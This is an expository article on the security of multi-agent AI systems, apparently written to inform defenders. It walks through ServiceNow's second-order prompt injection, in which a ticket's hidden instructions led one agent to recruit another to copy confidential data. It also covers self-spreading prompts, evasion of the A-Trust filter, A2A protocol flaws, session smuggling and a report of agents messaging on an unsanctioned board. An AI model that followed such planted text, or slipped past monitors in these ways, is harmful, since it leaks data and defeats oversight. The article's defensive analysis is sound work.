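Aaron Costello of AppOmni, who found the account-linking flaw in ServiceNow's chatbot, had earlier shown a similar problem in the company's Now Assist agents. These agents can find and call one another even if no developer has connected them. An engine assigns the tasks, and when it needs help it uses a component called the Orchestrator to find the most suitable agent.

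According to AppOmni, three default settings make this possible. Both language models that customers could choose support agent discovery. Agents published to the same channel automatically join the same team. Publishing an agent also marks it as discoverable by its teammates.

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One summarized and categorized support tickets. The other could read, create and update records in many tables. He then created a user with few rights, who could open tickets but not read other people's, and proceeded as follows:

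1. The low-ranking user opened a ticket with instructions in its description.
2. The administrator asked the first agent to categorize that ticket.
3. The agent read the instructions, which required it to copy the description of another, confidential ticket into this one before finishing its task. They also suggested looking for other agents if it couldn't do this alone.
4. The system recruited the record-management agent, which read the confidential ticket and copied its text.
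5. The low-ranking user opened his own ticket and read the result.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In further tests, Costello used more complex instructions to give a user the administrator role. He could also send data out by email where the installation supported it.

AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* paraphrases the ticket as telling the agent to ignore its instructions. The text AppOmni published instead presented the copying as a condition for completing the original task, so the agent could follow it without appearing to abandon the administrator's request.

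The access checks worked as designed but did not help, because Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of the person who started the conversation. Here that was the administrator, who was entitled to read both tickets. The system did not record that the request to copy one ticket into the other came from somebody with fewer rights. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses one person's authority to carry out another's wishes.

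The experiment shows even less about trust in peers than the one by Lupinacci and colleagues. The second agent had little reason to refuse its task, which came from its own platform and was backed by an administrator's rights. The first agent could only read and summarize by itself, but it could get the second agent to write.

### ServiceNow's response

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended. It updated its documentation, which now describes the potential risks of these settings more clearly, according to The Hacker News (2025). AdExchanger reported that the company also emailed customers about communication between agents and credited Costello, but left the feature on by default. Costello thinks customers should have to switch it on themselves.

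ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance* describes layered controls over who can invoke each agent and what data it can access, and subjects agents to the same access rules as the rest of the platform. Those rules would not have stopped AppOmni's test, because the administrator satisfied them. An undated entry in one of ServiceNow's release notes reports a fix for built-in support agents that were "unintentionally discoverable". The fix sounds related, but the entry doesn't mention the test and may concern a separate mistake.

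ServiceNow's position is defensible up to a point. Agents that could not call one another would be much less useful, and customers can change all the settings involved. But the risky combination needs no action from the customer, and an administrator who publishes two agents may not realize that they can now call each other. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, classes the finding as risk research, not as an incident. AppOmni's commercial interest is also relevant. On 19 November, the same month as the press coverage, it launched a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents (AppOmni, 2025).

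AppOmni mainly recommends running powerful tools in supervised mode, where a person confirms each action. This helps more here than in the account-linking attack, because the real administrator would see the confirmation request. She would still have to notice that categorizing a ticket shouldn't involve copying text from another one.

AppOmni also advises customers to separate agents into small teams, each limited to one kind of task. An agent that reads text from strangers would then have no powerful agent on its team to recruit. The shop's equivalent would be to let the reader agent contact the payments agent only through a form with fixed fields, such as an order number and a type of complaint.

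### Spread from agent to agent

Costello's instructions moved one step, from the ticket to a second agent. They could have spread further if the second agent's output had carried them to a third. The possible routes form a communication graph. Each agent is a point, and an arrow runs from one agent to another if the first agent's output can enter the second's input.

Suppose four agents work in a chain, and a hostile text has taken over the first. Each time a compromised agent messages the next one, the text has a 50% chance of taking over that agent too. The probability of takeover is 0.5 for the second agent, 0.5² = 0.25 for the third and 0.5³ = 0.125 for the fourth, so the text takes over 0.875 further agents on average.

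Suppose all four agents can write to one another, and each affected agent gets one chance to pass the text to each of the others. The text can reach the fourth agent directly or through one or both of the other two, and the probability that at least one route works is 0.75. The probability is the same for the second and third agents, so the average rises to 2.25 further agents. This increase comes from the additional paths, since the messages are no more persuasive than before.

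In a larger system, an attack's early growth depends on how many others each affected agent takes over. If an agent can write to k new agents and each message succeeds with probability p, that number is kp on average. With ten colleagues and p = 0.2, an agent takes over two on average, and each of those may take over two more. In a team of four, an agent has three colleagues and, with the same p, takes over an average of 0.6, so the spread tends to die out. The attack also can't leave the team unless a member writes to someone outside it.

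These calculations treat every attempt as independent, which is doubtful if all the agents use the same language model. A text that works on one will probably work on the rest. In the extreme case, it has a 50% chance of taking over every agent and otherwise takes over none. The risk to the last agent in the chain then rises from 12.5% to 50%, while the risk in the fully connected group falls from 75% to 50%.

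Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) named and demonstrated an attack in which malicious prompts copy themselves from one agent to the next. According to a summary by Lupinacci and colleagues, more capable models carried out the attack more effectively, and labelling messages from agents was not a sufficient defence on its own. They also note that the spread depended on the agents' interactions with their surroundings as well as on direct messages. A graph that shows only direct messages could therefore miss a path between two agents that never write to each other but share a mailbox or a database.

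Agents can communicate through channels that the operator never intended. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board.

Other experiments measure how much one bad agent harms a group's work, without requiring the bad text to copy itself. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of four agents, either in a chain or fully connected, and larger groups in a tree. In one attack, a language model rewrote a single agent's messages to introduce errors. On physics questions, this raised the fully connected group's error rate from 39.6% to 74.5%. Compromising two more of the four agents raised it only to 77.4%.

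The fully connected group was also affected most on mathematics problems. But the chain did worst on a set of general-knowledge questions, and the layout made almost no difference on programming tasks. Restricting which agents can write to each other limits where a bad message can go, but it also leaves fewer agents that might catch the error.

Slower forms of spread have received little study. An instruction could stay in one agent's memory for weeks before it reaches another agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classified 116 papers by the part of the system they concern and by how quickly the threat acts. Only 9 of the 144 classifications were for slow threats to coordination between agents, the wider supply of tools, or oversight. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested for slow threats in any part of a system. One person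 did all the classification, so the exact count is uncertain, but a few misclassified papers would hardly change the overall result.

### Scoring a peer's messages

If a receiving agent can't tell good requests from bad ones, another program could judge them first. A-Trust, a program proposed by He and colleagues, rates each message on factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, freedom from bias, clarity and language quality. The researchers derive these six properties partly from the philosopher Paul Grice's work on conversation.

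A-Trust doesn't ask a model for its opinion of the message. It examines what happens inside a model, by default Llama 3.1 8B, as it reads the message after a description of the task and the earlier conversation. The model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. An attention head gives each token a weight that determines how much that token contributes to the next step. For head h in layer l, and a message M of n tokens with weights α₁ to αₙ, A-Trust takes the geometric mean:

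Attn(M) = (α₁ · α₂ · … · αₙ)^(1/n)

If a message had three tokens with weights of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.01, their product would be 0.000008 and its cube root 0.02. A-Trust then averages each head's results over all the layers, which leaves 32 numbers per message.

To interpret these numbers, the researchers assembled more than 20,000 messages, each of which violated either exactly one of the six properties or none. Different violations tended to activate different heads. For each property, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weighs the 32 numbers and estimates the probability of a violation. A message is rejected if any probability exceeds the threshold for that property.

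Factual accuracy was the hardest to judge. The best single threshold caught 91% of false messages but also flagged 33% of messages without factual errors, so the researchers added a second threshold and sent uncertain cases to another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could check them with Google Search.

In tests of four attacks on four sets of questions, A-Trust detected between 77% and 90% of the malicious messages and wrongly flagged about 7% to 10% of the messages in ordinary work. A language model asked to rate the messages detected between 50% and 68% and took nearly 12 seconds per message, compared with 0.4 seconds for A-Trust.

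The benefit of detection depended on the attack. One attacker intercepted and changed messages so that the group refused to answer. In the fully connected group on physics questions, A-Trust reduced this attack's success rate from 94.6% to 23.5%. For the attack that introduced errors, A-Trust reduced the group's error rate from 74.5% to 49.1%, close to the 42.6% error rate with A-Trust and no attack.

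The paper reports that the filter reduced accuracy on ordinary work by less than 2%, but its own results show larger losses in several cases. The largest was on programming tasks in the fully connected group, where the error rate rose from 28.7% to 32.8%, so the filter evidently rejected some useful messages.

All six properties describe how good a message is as communication, and none covers what the sender is allowed to tell other agents to do. Suppose the courier's compromised agent reports that the parcel for order 81 is lost. The report is relevant, consistent, unbiased, clear and well written. It is also false, but Google Search can't show where one parcel is. A-Trust would have little basis for rejecting the report, and might be more likely to reject an honest one in poor English.

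### When a trusted peer turns hostile

A-Trust also keeps a record for each agent. In the tests, the system removed an agent if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries had been flagged. This rule identified every malicious agent without misidentifying any honest ones. With the rule in place, the attack that made groups refuse to answer succeeded less than 3% of the time.

The malicious agents in these tests misbehaved persistently, which is the easiest pattern for such a record to detect. A careful attacker would take over an agent with a good history and use it sparingly. Suppose the courier's agent lies in one message out of ten, and A-Trust catches 85% of the lies but wrongly flags 8% of the honest messages. A-Trust would then flag about 16% of that agent's messages (0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 8%) and 8% of an honest agent's, both far below the 80% limit. The shop could lower the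 limit, but it might then remove an honest courier after a short run of false alarms.

He and colleagues discuss this attacker but don't include it in their tests. They argue that the message filter would catch the harmful messages and that the record would expose the attacker once its behaviour changed. The filter argument assumes that the attacker's lies look like the malicious messages in the tests. The record argument doesn't fit the 80% rule, since an agent that sends one message per query would need flags on 17 of 20 messages before the system removed it. By then, a peer whose reports lead to refunds could have done considerable damage.

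The A-Trust paper calls it unrealistic for an attacker to tune his messages until A-Trust accepts them, because he would need access to the system. But he could build a fairly close copy and practise on that, since the model that A-Trust reads is freely available and the researchers have released their code and data. The attackers in the email experiments trained against an imitation agent in much the same way.

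Message signatures would not solve this problem either, because a compromised agent can sign false messages with a genuine key. An agent's past record is evidence about whoever controlled it at the time, and the receiver usually can't tell when that control changes.

A trust score can still help the shop decide which of the courier's reports an employee should check first, but it is a poor reason to pay a refund without a check. OpenAI similarly advises companies to prevent untrusted context from authorizing consequential actions on its own. For the shop, this means the customer's identity, which the runtime attaches to the refund tool call, must also accompany the reader's request to the payments agent. The customer's limits then apply however many agents have passed the request along.

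## What the Agent2Agent protocol verifies

The shop owns both the reader agent and the payments agent, so it can give them the same rules. The courier's agent belongs to another company, so the two companies need a common way to exchange requests. A2A is the most widely backed protocol for this. Google introduced it in April 2025 and that June passed its governance to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. More than 150 organizations supported it within a year, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*. Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* (2025) calls it the dominant standard for communication between agents.

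In A2A, the agent that makes a request is the client and the agent that receives it is the server. The same agent can be a server in one exchange and a client in the next. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* marks each rule as mandatory (MUST), recommended (SHOULD) or optional (MAY). *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of A2A version 1.0, divides an exchange into six stages: discovery, authentication, initiation, execution, interruption and termination.

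### Discovery

Suppose the shop's reader agent needs to query the courier's agent for the location of the parcel for order 81. It starts with the courier's Agent Card, a JSON file that gives an A2A agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements. Every server must make a card available. The client can fetch it from a fixed path on the server's domain, look it up in a registry or get it from its own operator's settings. The card must include the agent's name, description, address and skills, but the login schemes and signature are optional.

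If the courier signs its card, the shop should verify at least one signature before trusting it. A card's signature covers a standardized form of the content, whereas a webhook's covers the raw bytes. Before signing or checking a card, each side removes the signature field and certain default values, sorts the remaining fields by name and strips unnecessary spaces. These steps are easy to get wrong. For example, an empty list of extensions must be removed, but an empty list of skills must be kept because that field is mandatory, so a program that kept both would reject a genuine card.

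AG2's *Card Signing* explains that an attacker who substitutes a false card can redirect the client's calls to another host, drop a login requirement or advertise skills that the real agent lacks. In AG2, a framework for building agents, signing and verifying are separate settings, and both are off by default. The courier could therefore sign every card it publishes without the shop checking any of them. The work is small because the software kits for A2A already include the necessary functions, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

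A valid signature on an Agent Card does not by itself prove who issued the card. The client finds the public key using a key identifier and sometimes a web address, both taken from the signature's header. An attacker who substitutes a card can therefore sign it with his own key and put his own address in the header, and the signature will verify. The client can prevent this by keeping a store of trusted keys, but the specification makes the store optional. The card also has a version number but no issue date, so an old card will pass for as long as its key remains valid, even if the card's owner has since given up the address it lists.

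The shop can protect itself most simply by entering the courier's domain in its settings and fetching the card from there over HTTPS. That gives about as much assurance as a signature whose key comes from the same domain. Signing matters more when the card comes through a registry or another go-between that could have altered it.

### Authentication and initiation

The Agent2Agent protocol requires encrypted connections in production but only recommends that clients check the server's certificate. This is odd, because encryption doesn't help a client that has connected to an impostor. Most HTTP libraries check certificates by default, so in practice the check happens unless a developer turns it off.

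The server must authenticate every request according to the scheme on its card, such as an API key, OAuth or mutual TLS (in which both sides present certificates). The client obtains the credential outside A2A and sends it with each request. Implementers decide what an authenticated client may do. The specification's examples use bearer tokens. Like Telegram's secret token, these are not tied to the message, so a relay between the two agents could still change it.

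Each message has an identifier, a role and one or more parts, which can be text, files or structured data. A client's message has the role "user" and a server's reply has the role "agent". These labels only show which side sent the message, so a framework that copies them into a model's input will give a client agent's text the same authority as a user's.

The server may use the message identifier to detect duplicates, but it doesn't have to. Suppose the courier's agent reports a lost parcel, loses its connection before the reply arrives and sends the report again. A server that follows every mandatory rule could start work on both reports, and the shop would depend on its refund service to detect the duplicate refund.

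The server responds with either a message or a task, which is a unit of work with its own state. It must create the task's identifier itself and return an error if a client names a task that doesn't exist. Related tasks can share a context, which groups them into one conversation. For a context, the server may instead accept an identifier that the client proposes.

### Execution and push notifications

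While the server works, the client can request the task's state at intervals, keep a connection open for a stream of updates, or register a webhook. Streams and webhooks are optional, and the server declares on its card whether it supports them. If it offers streams, it must deliver events in order. When a client requests a list of tasks, the server must return only those the client is allowed to see.

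A2A calls its webhooks push notifications. The shop gives the courier's server an address and, optionally, a token and login details. The courier's server must use any login details it received and must attempt delivery at least once, and it may retry. The shop must acknowledge the notification and check that it expects the task. The specification recommends, but does not require, that the shop also verify the source and handle duplicates safely. Its notification format has no signature over the body and no signed timestamp, so it offers less protection than Standard Webhooks. Anyone who learns the token and the task's identifier can forge a notification that the parcel is lost.

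As with payment webhooks, the shop can fetch the task's state itself instead of relying on the notification. The shop then knows what the courier's agent reports, but it still hasn't verified where the parcel is.

Push notifications also put the sending server at risk, because the client decides where they go. A malicious client could register an address inside the server's network, which outsiders can't reach, and have the server send requests there, an attack called server-side request forgery. The client could also register a stranger's address and create enough tasks to flood it. According to cybersecurity-notes, a collection of study notes, the project's guidance is that servers should check the address. But checking that the address is public doesn't show that the client controls it. To confirm control, the server would have to send a random value to the address and wait for the client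 to return it.

### Interruption and termination

A server can pause a task when it needs more input or an authorization, such as a login for another service or a person's approval. To have the client arrange an authorization, the server must put the task in a special state and, unless the two have agreed otherwise, explain what it needs. By default, it must receive the credential outside A2A. The client can respond, refuse or pass the request to someone else. The specification sets no deadline, so a task could wait indefinitely.

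A task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The server must then refuse further messages to it and close its streams, but the client can start another task in the same context. Servers should deliver results as artifacts, A2A's name for a task's output, and keep messages for discussion. Under the protocol, "completed" means only that the server has finished, so the courier's agent can complete a task with a false report without violating the protocol.

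### Order 81 over two hops

Suppose the courier's agent starts the exchange by reporting to the shop's reader agent that the parcel for order 81 is lost. The reader agent then asks the payments agent to refund 120 euros. Both messages use A2A.

On the first hop, the courier's agent is the client. It connects over TLS and presents its token, and the reader's server confirms that the token belongs to the courier. The server creates a task and a context for the report. At this point, the shop's software has identified which company sent the message.

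As the client on the second hop, the reader sends a new request with its own credential and a new message identifier. MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks* says each broker (an agent that passes work to others) also generates its own context and task identifiers, so in such a network those identifiers differ between the two hops. The protocol lets the payments agent verify that the reader sent the request, but not that the courier reported a loss, what exactly the courier wrote or whether the shop has accepted the report.

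The reader's program can put the courier's identity in the message's metadata, a free-form field for extra information. This works reasonably well inside the shop if the model can't write to the field, because the payments agent is trusting a program with the same owner. It would work poorly between companies, because each intermediary could enter any name.

A request for approval can also go to the wrong party. Suppose the payments agent pauses its task because it needs authorization for the refund. The reader is itself working on a task for the courier, and the specification allows an agent to pass an authorization request to its own client. The reader could therefore ask the courier's agent to approve a refund that the courier has no authority to order. The shop has to configure the reader to send these requests to the owner's administration page instead.

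### Eleven flaws under full compliance

Lotfi and colleagues looked for weaknesses that would remain if every party fully complied with the specification, which they define as obeying all mandatory and recommended rules and turning on every optional safeguard. Unsigned cards therefore don't count as a flaw. Real deployments that leave out optional checks will have further problems.

They used language models to turn the specification into 929 formal statements, of which only 283 described a state or a change of state. Most of the others recorded which fields an object must have. From the 283 they built a finite-state machine, which shows the conditions an exchange can be in and the events that move it from one to another. After removing duplicates, they had 37 states and 76 transitions. They then used a model to search the state machine for steps that lacked a check, and used another pass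 to try to refute each finding by looking for a rule that would prevent the attack.

Five searches produced 17 distinct candidates, one of which the automated check rejected. The paper's first three authors reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate and rejected four because an existing rule already prevented the attack. Excluding the duplicate, precision (the share of reported findings that are correct) was 11/15, or 73.3%. The method still needs a human reviewer because about a quarter of the distinct findings that passed the automated check were wrong.

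The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of real flaws that a method finds. This score is less informative because its formula, 2 × 11 / (2 × 11 + 4), is correct only if the method missed no flaws, and nobody has an independent list of A2A's flaws to check that against. On 14 older protocols with known state machines, the same software recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions. If it performed similarly on A2A, it may have missed some flaws.

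For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification. It proposed nine attacks in two runs, and none passed the same checks, mostly because a rule elsewhere in the specification already prevented them. The comparison is somewhat uneven, with two runs against five, but the result is clear because all nine attacks failed.

| Stage | Flaws found | Main harm |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Skills that nobody has attested; weak rules on which signing keys to trust | A false agent receives confidential work |
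| Initiation | Contexts open to other clients | Leaked and corrupted conversations |
| Execution | Streams that continue after access ends; no integrity check on pieces of a result; conflicts between simultaneous requests; unverified webhook addresses | Leaked or altered data, overload |
| Interruption | Authorization wider than needed; identity lost over several hops; agents that wait for each other in a circle; no time limit on pauses | Misused credentials, stuck tasks |

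The problems on the list vary widely in seriousness. An operator can solve the missing time limit with a timer, for example. Lotfi and colleagues describe three of the flaws in detail.

A task belongs to the client that created it, but the specification doesn't assign an owner to a context. A client may start a new task in an existing context by giving its identifier, and the server should use the earlier conversation to answer. Suppose the shop works with two couriers and lets them choose their own context identifiers. The first courier uses `order-81`. The second logs in with its own valid credential, starts a task in the same context and asks for a summary of the conversation so far. The answer may include the customer's address. The second courier can also add false statements, which the shop's agent will later read as part of its conversation with the first courier.

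The attacker has to know the identifier. If the server generates random ones, the attacker can't realistically guess one and needs a leak, perhaps from a log. The specification also has a general rule that servers must refuse clients who lack permission, but that rule has little effect until somebody decides who has permission to use a context. The proposed fix is for the server to record each context's creator and reject everyone else, unless the creator has agreed to share the context.

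**An agent's identity can be lost over several hops.** Suppose a user gives a task to agent A, which passes part of it to agent B, which passes part of that to agent C. An attacker controls B. When C needs access to an outside service, its request for authorization travels back through B and A to the user. The request appears to come from A, and neither the user nor the service that issues the credential has a verified record of which agent asked or why. B can keep any credential that passes through it and reuse it for something else.

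The risk of theft depends on how the credential is delivered. The specification recommends sending it directly to the agent that needs it, in which case B never sees it. If the agents have agreed to pass credentials along the chain, the specification warns that every agent in it can see them and recommends binding each credential to the agent that requested it. Lotfi and colleagues object that nobody can bind credentials reliably when the protocol doesn't identify the requesting agent. Their objection seems right. Even with direct delivery, a user who can't tell which agent is asking could approve a request that B invented.

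**Unattested skills.** An agent describes its own skills on its card, and no rule requires anyone to check them. A dishonest company could publish a correctly signed card for an agent that claims to trace lost parcels. If the shop's agent chose that agent, the company would receive customers' names and addresses and could return an invented report. The signature proves who published the card, so it offers little protection against a dishonest publisher. Lotfi and colleagues propose that a third party sign the skills it has examined. They acknowledge that this wouldn't show how the agent behaves once it is running.

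The researchers also wrote formal models for these three flaws in Alloy and TLA+, languages that let a program search for a sequence of steps that breaks a stated rule. The program found such a sequence for each flaw with A2A's existing protections, and found none with the proposed fix. These results depend on how faithfully the models represent the protocol.

The researchers reported the context and identity flaws, which they consider the most severe, to A2A's maintainers. They say the project's Technical Steering Committee has responded and is working with them on changes to the specification. The existing rules still apply, so an organization that uses A2A has to add its own check of who owns a context.

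### Inherited authority and the current request

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, built a version of the missing record of identity and attacked it. Their test case is a made-up health insurance claim. A reimbursement client starts the request, a patient's agent states what it authorizes, a hospital's agent validates the claim and an insurer's agent decides on it. The request follows a fixed path that all four know in advance.

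The insurer has to establish that the hospital sent the request and nobody has changed it, and that the patient authorized this claim, for this amount, before the hospital became involved. It needs separate evidence for each, because the hospital's signature doesn't establish the patient's consent, and whoever presents genuine evidence of that consent could have copied it. Similarly, for order 81, the payments agent can authenticate the reader but also needs evidence of the authority behind the refund.

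The researchers tested four configurations, each of which kept the checks of the one before:

| Configuration | What it adds | Median processing time | Message size |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | The basic A2A workflow | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | Signed information about the current caller | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2 | Evidence of inherited authority | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| C3 | A signature on each request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

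The evidence in C2 contains the origin of the workflow, a hash of the authorization's terms, the path so far, a start and end time and a single-use authorization number. An HMAC protects all of it. If someone changes the amount in the message, the hash of the terms no longer matches the one in the evidence. In C3 each agent also signs its request with an Ed25519 key. The signature covers the sender, the receiver, the text, the protected metadata and a single-use request number. Checking both numbers catches two kinds of replay. A copied request fails because its request number has already appeared. If the hospital signs a new request around an authorization that the insurer has already used, the request number is new, but the insurer rejects the request because the authorization number has already appeared.

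The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks. Five of the 15 were variations on one idea, each changing a different term of the authorization. Donno and colleagues also repeated five attacks 100 times each, and the system rejected all 500 attempts. This shows that the code behaves consistently, but, as they point out, it isn't a detection rate for attacks in general.

The attack that succeeded added the power to approve reimbursements to what the patient's agent had passed to the hospital. The verifier checked that the right agents appeared in the right order but didn't compare their powers. It should also have required

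Scopeᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Scopeᵢ

at every hop, where Scopeᵢ is the set of actions that agent i may perform and ⊆ means "is contained in". An agent could then pass on all its authority or part of it, but never more than it had. The researchers tested the path check alone here, so an outsider without the HMAC key could not have used this gap to get past the whole system.

In a separate test, the attacker had the shared HMAC key, which the hospital's agent legitimately holds because it has to add itself to the path. The agent changed the maximum claim from 120 euros to 9,000, recomputed the hash and the HMAC, and signed the request with its own key. Every check passed. A valid HMAC shows that the evidence came from someone with the key, which every component that creates or checks evidence shares. It can't show that the terms are still the ones the patient set.

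This result is more serious than the one failure in 15 because the attacker needs no trick. The shop would make the same mistake if it gave the reader's program the key that authenticates the owner's approvals. The reader should be able to carry an approval to the payments agent but not produce one.

The added delay of five milliseconds is negligible next to the time a language model takes to answer, although the measurement excludes network traffic and one run in twenty took more than 13 milliseconds. The prototype leaves some harder problems unsolved. It keeps its record of used numbers in memory, so a restart erases it, and the researchers didn't test two copies arriving at once or several servers sharing the work. Webhook receivers face the same problems, and a real payment system would have to solve them before going into use.

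### Instructions in cards and replies

All these checks concern who sent a message and what authority came with it. Two known attacks on A2A work through the text without breaking any of these checks.

One attack puts instructions in an Agent Card. When a client has several agents to choose from, a developer may give their cards to a model and let it pick. Each card describes in prose what its agent does, and its skills can include example prompts, so there is room for persuasive writing. A hostile description could tell the model to send every task to this agent, or to include the customer's full record with each request. Researchers at SpiderLabs in 2025 and at Keysight in March 2026 described attacks through card descriptions. The text reaches the model during discovery, before the two agents have exchanged any authenticated requests.

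A signature would only confirm that the attacker wrote the card. The shop can avoid the problem by listing its couriers in its settings and letting ordinary code choose the one that carried the parcel, so the model doesn't need to read a card. A company that wants its agents to discover new partners by themselves can't do this. It should at least write its own short descriptions of agents that somebody has approved, and show the model those instead of the cards.

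The second attack is session smuggling, which Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks, described in 2025. After a client starts an exchange, a malicious server slips in extra instructions before delivering the expected answer. For example, the reader asks the courier's compromised agent where parcel 81 is. The courier's agent pauses the task and replies that it needs the customer's telephone number to continue. After the reader supplies it, the courier's agent asks for the customer's other recent orders, then completes the task with an ordinary tracking report, so an employee who sees only the report will notice nothing.

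Each step is a normal use of the interruption stage, and A2A sets no limit on the number of pauses. The attacker can also adapt each question to the last answer, which isn't possible in a single hostile email. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* lists "comprehensive input sanitization" among the protections for A2A, but sanitization is difficult here because a courier might legitimately need a telephone number. It is more dependable to decide in advance which facts the reader may give a courier, such as the order number and the delivery address, and have ordinary code refuse everything else. The shop could also cap the number of pauses and keep the full exchange for review.

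### Whether the protocol should do more

A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* explains that the protocol deliberately treats agents as ordinary business applications on the web and leaves much of the verification to the security systems that companies already have. There is a good case for this, because OAuth and TLS have had years of scrutiny and a new login system made for agents would probably have been worse. Similarly, HTTPS protects the connection to a website and identifies the domain, and nobody considers it broken just because a site with a valid certificate can publish false information. A protocol that judged content would need rules that only the receiving business knows, such as when a courier may tell a shop that a parcel is lost.

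This is a fairly good answer to the complaint about unattested skills, because companies already check suppliers through contracts and references, which a field in an agent card could hardly replace. It is also an answer to the two text-based attacks, in the sense that no message format could have prevented them. The client's developers decide what the model reads and what it may disclose.

The defence is weaker for contexts, because A2A could restrict each context to its creator without judging any content, and it already restricts access to tasks. Operators can add this rule to their own servers, but the developers of OpenClaw's messaging adapters also each had to write the same check alone, and several got it wrong.

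The comparison with HTTPS fails when identity is lost between agents. HTTPS connects two parties, whereas A2A explicitly provides for chains of agents that pass tasks and authorization requests to one another. If the reader didn't send the courier's identity, the payments agent can't recover it, however well its developers did their work. Every agent in the chain has to carry the same record in the same format, so somebody has to standardize that record.

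The record could be an extension instead of part of the core. Donno and colleagues built theirs without changing A2A's core rules, which is a point in favour of the current design. But if a server doesn't support the extension version a client requests, it should normally ignore the extension and carry on, so one such agent in the middle of a chain could drop the record without any error. A server can mark an extension as required on its card, and it must then refuse clients that don't support it. The payments agent should do this, so that a refund request without a record of its origin fails before the model reads it.

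## Signed messages and records of delegated authority

The payments agent needs evidence of where a refund request began, and that evidence must remain verifiable after the reader agent handles the request. A signature on the message stays with it, whereas an encrypted connection leaves nothing for a third party to check. If a relay changes order 81 to order 18 in the courier's signed report, the signature no longer matches. An auditor who checks a stored copy a month later will get the same result.

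Public-key signatures also help settle disputes. Suppose the courier denies that its agent reported the parcel lost. If the report was authenticated with a shared HMAC secret, the shop could have written it, because the shop holds the same secret. A report with a valid public-key signature must have come from someone with access to the courier's private key, so the courier would have to argue that somebody stole the key or took over the agent.

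Few agents sign their requests yet. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) cites the AI Agent Index, which found cryptographic request signing in only one of 30 deployed systems, ChatGPT Agent.

The general standard for signing web requests is HTTP Message Signatures, which the IETF published as RFC 9421 in 2024. The sender chooses which parts of a request to protect, such as the method, the destination and a hash of the body, then signs them together and puts the signature in a header. The signature applies only to that request, so it isn't passed beyond the recipient unless the recipient's software deliberately forwards the signed original.

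### Evidence the agent can't write

A signature is little help if the sender is wrong. As Ghosh (2026) writes in *PCM*, "a lying agent that signs with its own key signs its own lie". Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), therefore gives agents no keys. A separate service, the attesting signer, holds the keys, decides whether each tool call may go ahead, and records the calls in a log that the agent can't edit.

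The agent drafts a message with a sender, a receiver and a typed request. It can add claims about what has happened, grants of authority, and free text or data. The signer checks that the named sender is the agent asking for the signature. It then adds an identifier, the time and a single-use number, and signs everything together.

Version 0.1 allows four kinds of claim: a test suite passed, a named person approved a call, the agent reached a certain web host, or the agent wrote a certain file. The receiver's software marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed, and the result depends on who wrote the supporting record. The record can prove that tests passed if a separate program ran them and reported to the signer. If the agent ran them itself, the log holds only the agent's own report, which never proves a claim.

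The receiver also has to know that a record really is in the log, without downloading the whole log. PCM uses a Merkle tree for this. The signer hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains:

leaf = SHA256(0x00 ‖ record hash)

node = SHA256(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The signer signs the Merkle root and the number of records. To prove that a record is included, the sender supplies the neighbouring hashes along the path from that record to the root, and the receiver recomputes the root from the record and those hashes. The proof needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes for n records, which is 4 for a log of nine records and 20 for a log of a million. Changing a record changes its hash and every hash above it, so the recomputed root no longer matches the signed one.

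### The refund on order 81

Ghosh's own example is a refund of 120 dollars on an order numbered 81, under an approval for up to 200. In the shop's version, with euros, the reader asks the payments agent for the refund:

1. The reader asks the signer for a grant to request refunds of up to 200 euros on order 81 for one hour.
2. The signer asks the shop's owner, who approves exactly those terms through her own login. The log now holds the reader's call, the signer's question and her answer.
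3. The signer issues the grant. The reader drafts a request for 12,000 cents on order 81 and attaches the grant and the three records, and the signer signs the message.
4. The payments agent's software checks the signature, the addressee and whether the message is new. It then compares the request with the grant and verifies the records.

All three records are necessary because agents name their own calls. An agent could ask to read a harmless file, name that call "refund-81-approved", get a person to approve it, and cite the approval in a refund request. An early draft of PCM accepted this. The current version traces the approval back to the call it answered and checks any claim by the sender that the approval covers the current request.

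In Ghosh's demonstration, the receiver accepted the 120-dollar request and rejected one for 500 dollars under the same grant. It also rejected a message in which he had altered the hash of one record. When the sender added a claim, without evidence, that some tests had passed, the receiver returned "accept-unproven", which means that only the sender's word supports the claim.

PCM also handles a replay problem that Donno and colleagues left open in their reimbursement prototype, where a restart erases the list of used numbers and an old message can get through a second time. A PCM receiver rejects any message signed before its current list began, so an honest sender whose message was in transit during a restart has to ask for a new signature.

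None of this shows that the parcel is missing. PCM has no claim type for lost parcels, so the courier's report would travel as ordinary text. A new claim type could cite the courier's tracking log, but the courier would also run the signer that keeps that log. PCM is designed to protect against a compromised agent inside an honest company. A dishonest company can have its signer record anything, and Ghosh states that the receiver verifies what the signer signed, not whether it was correct. The owner's approval has a similar weakness, since a misleading summary of the ticket could persuade her to approve a refund that the shop doesn't owe.

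### Results and costs

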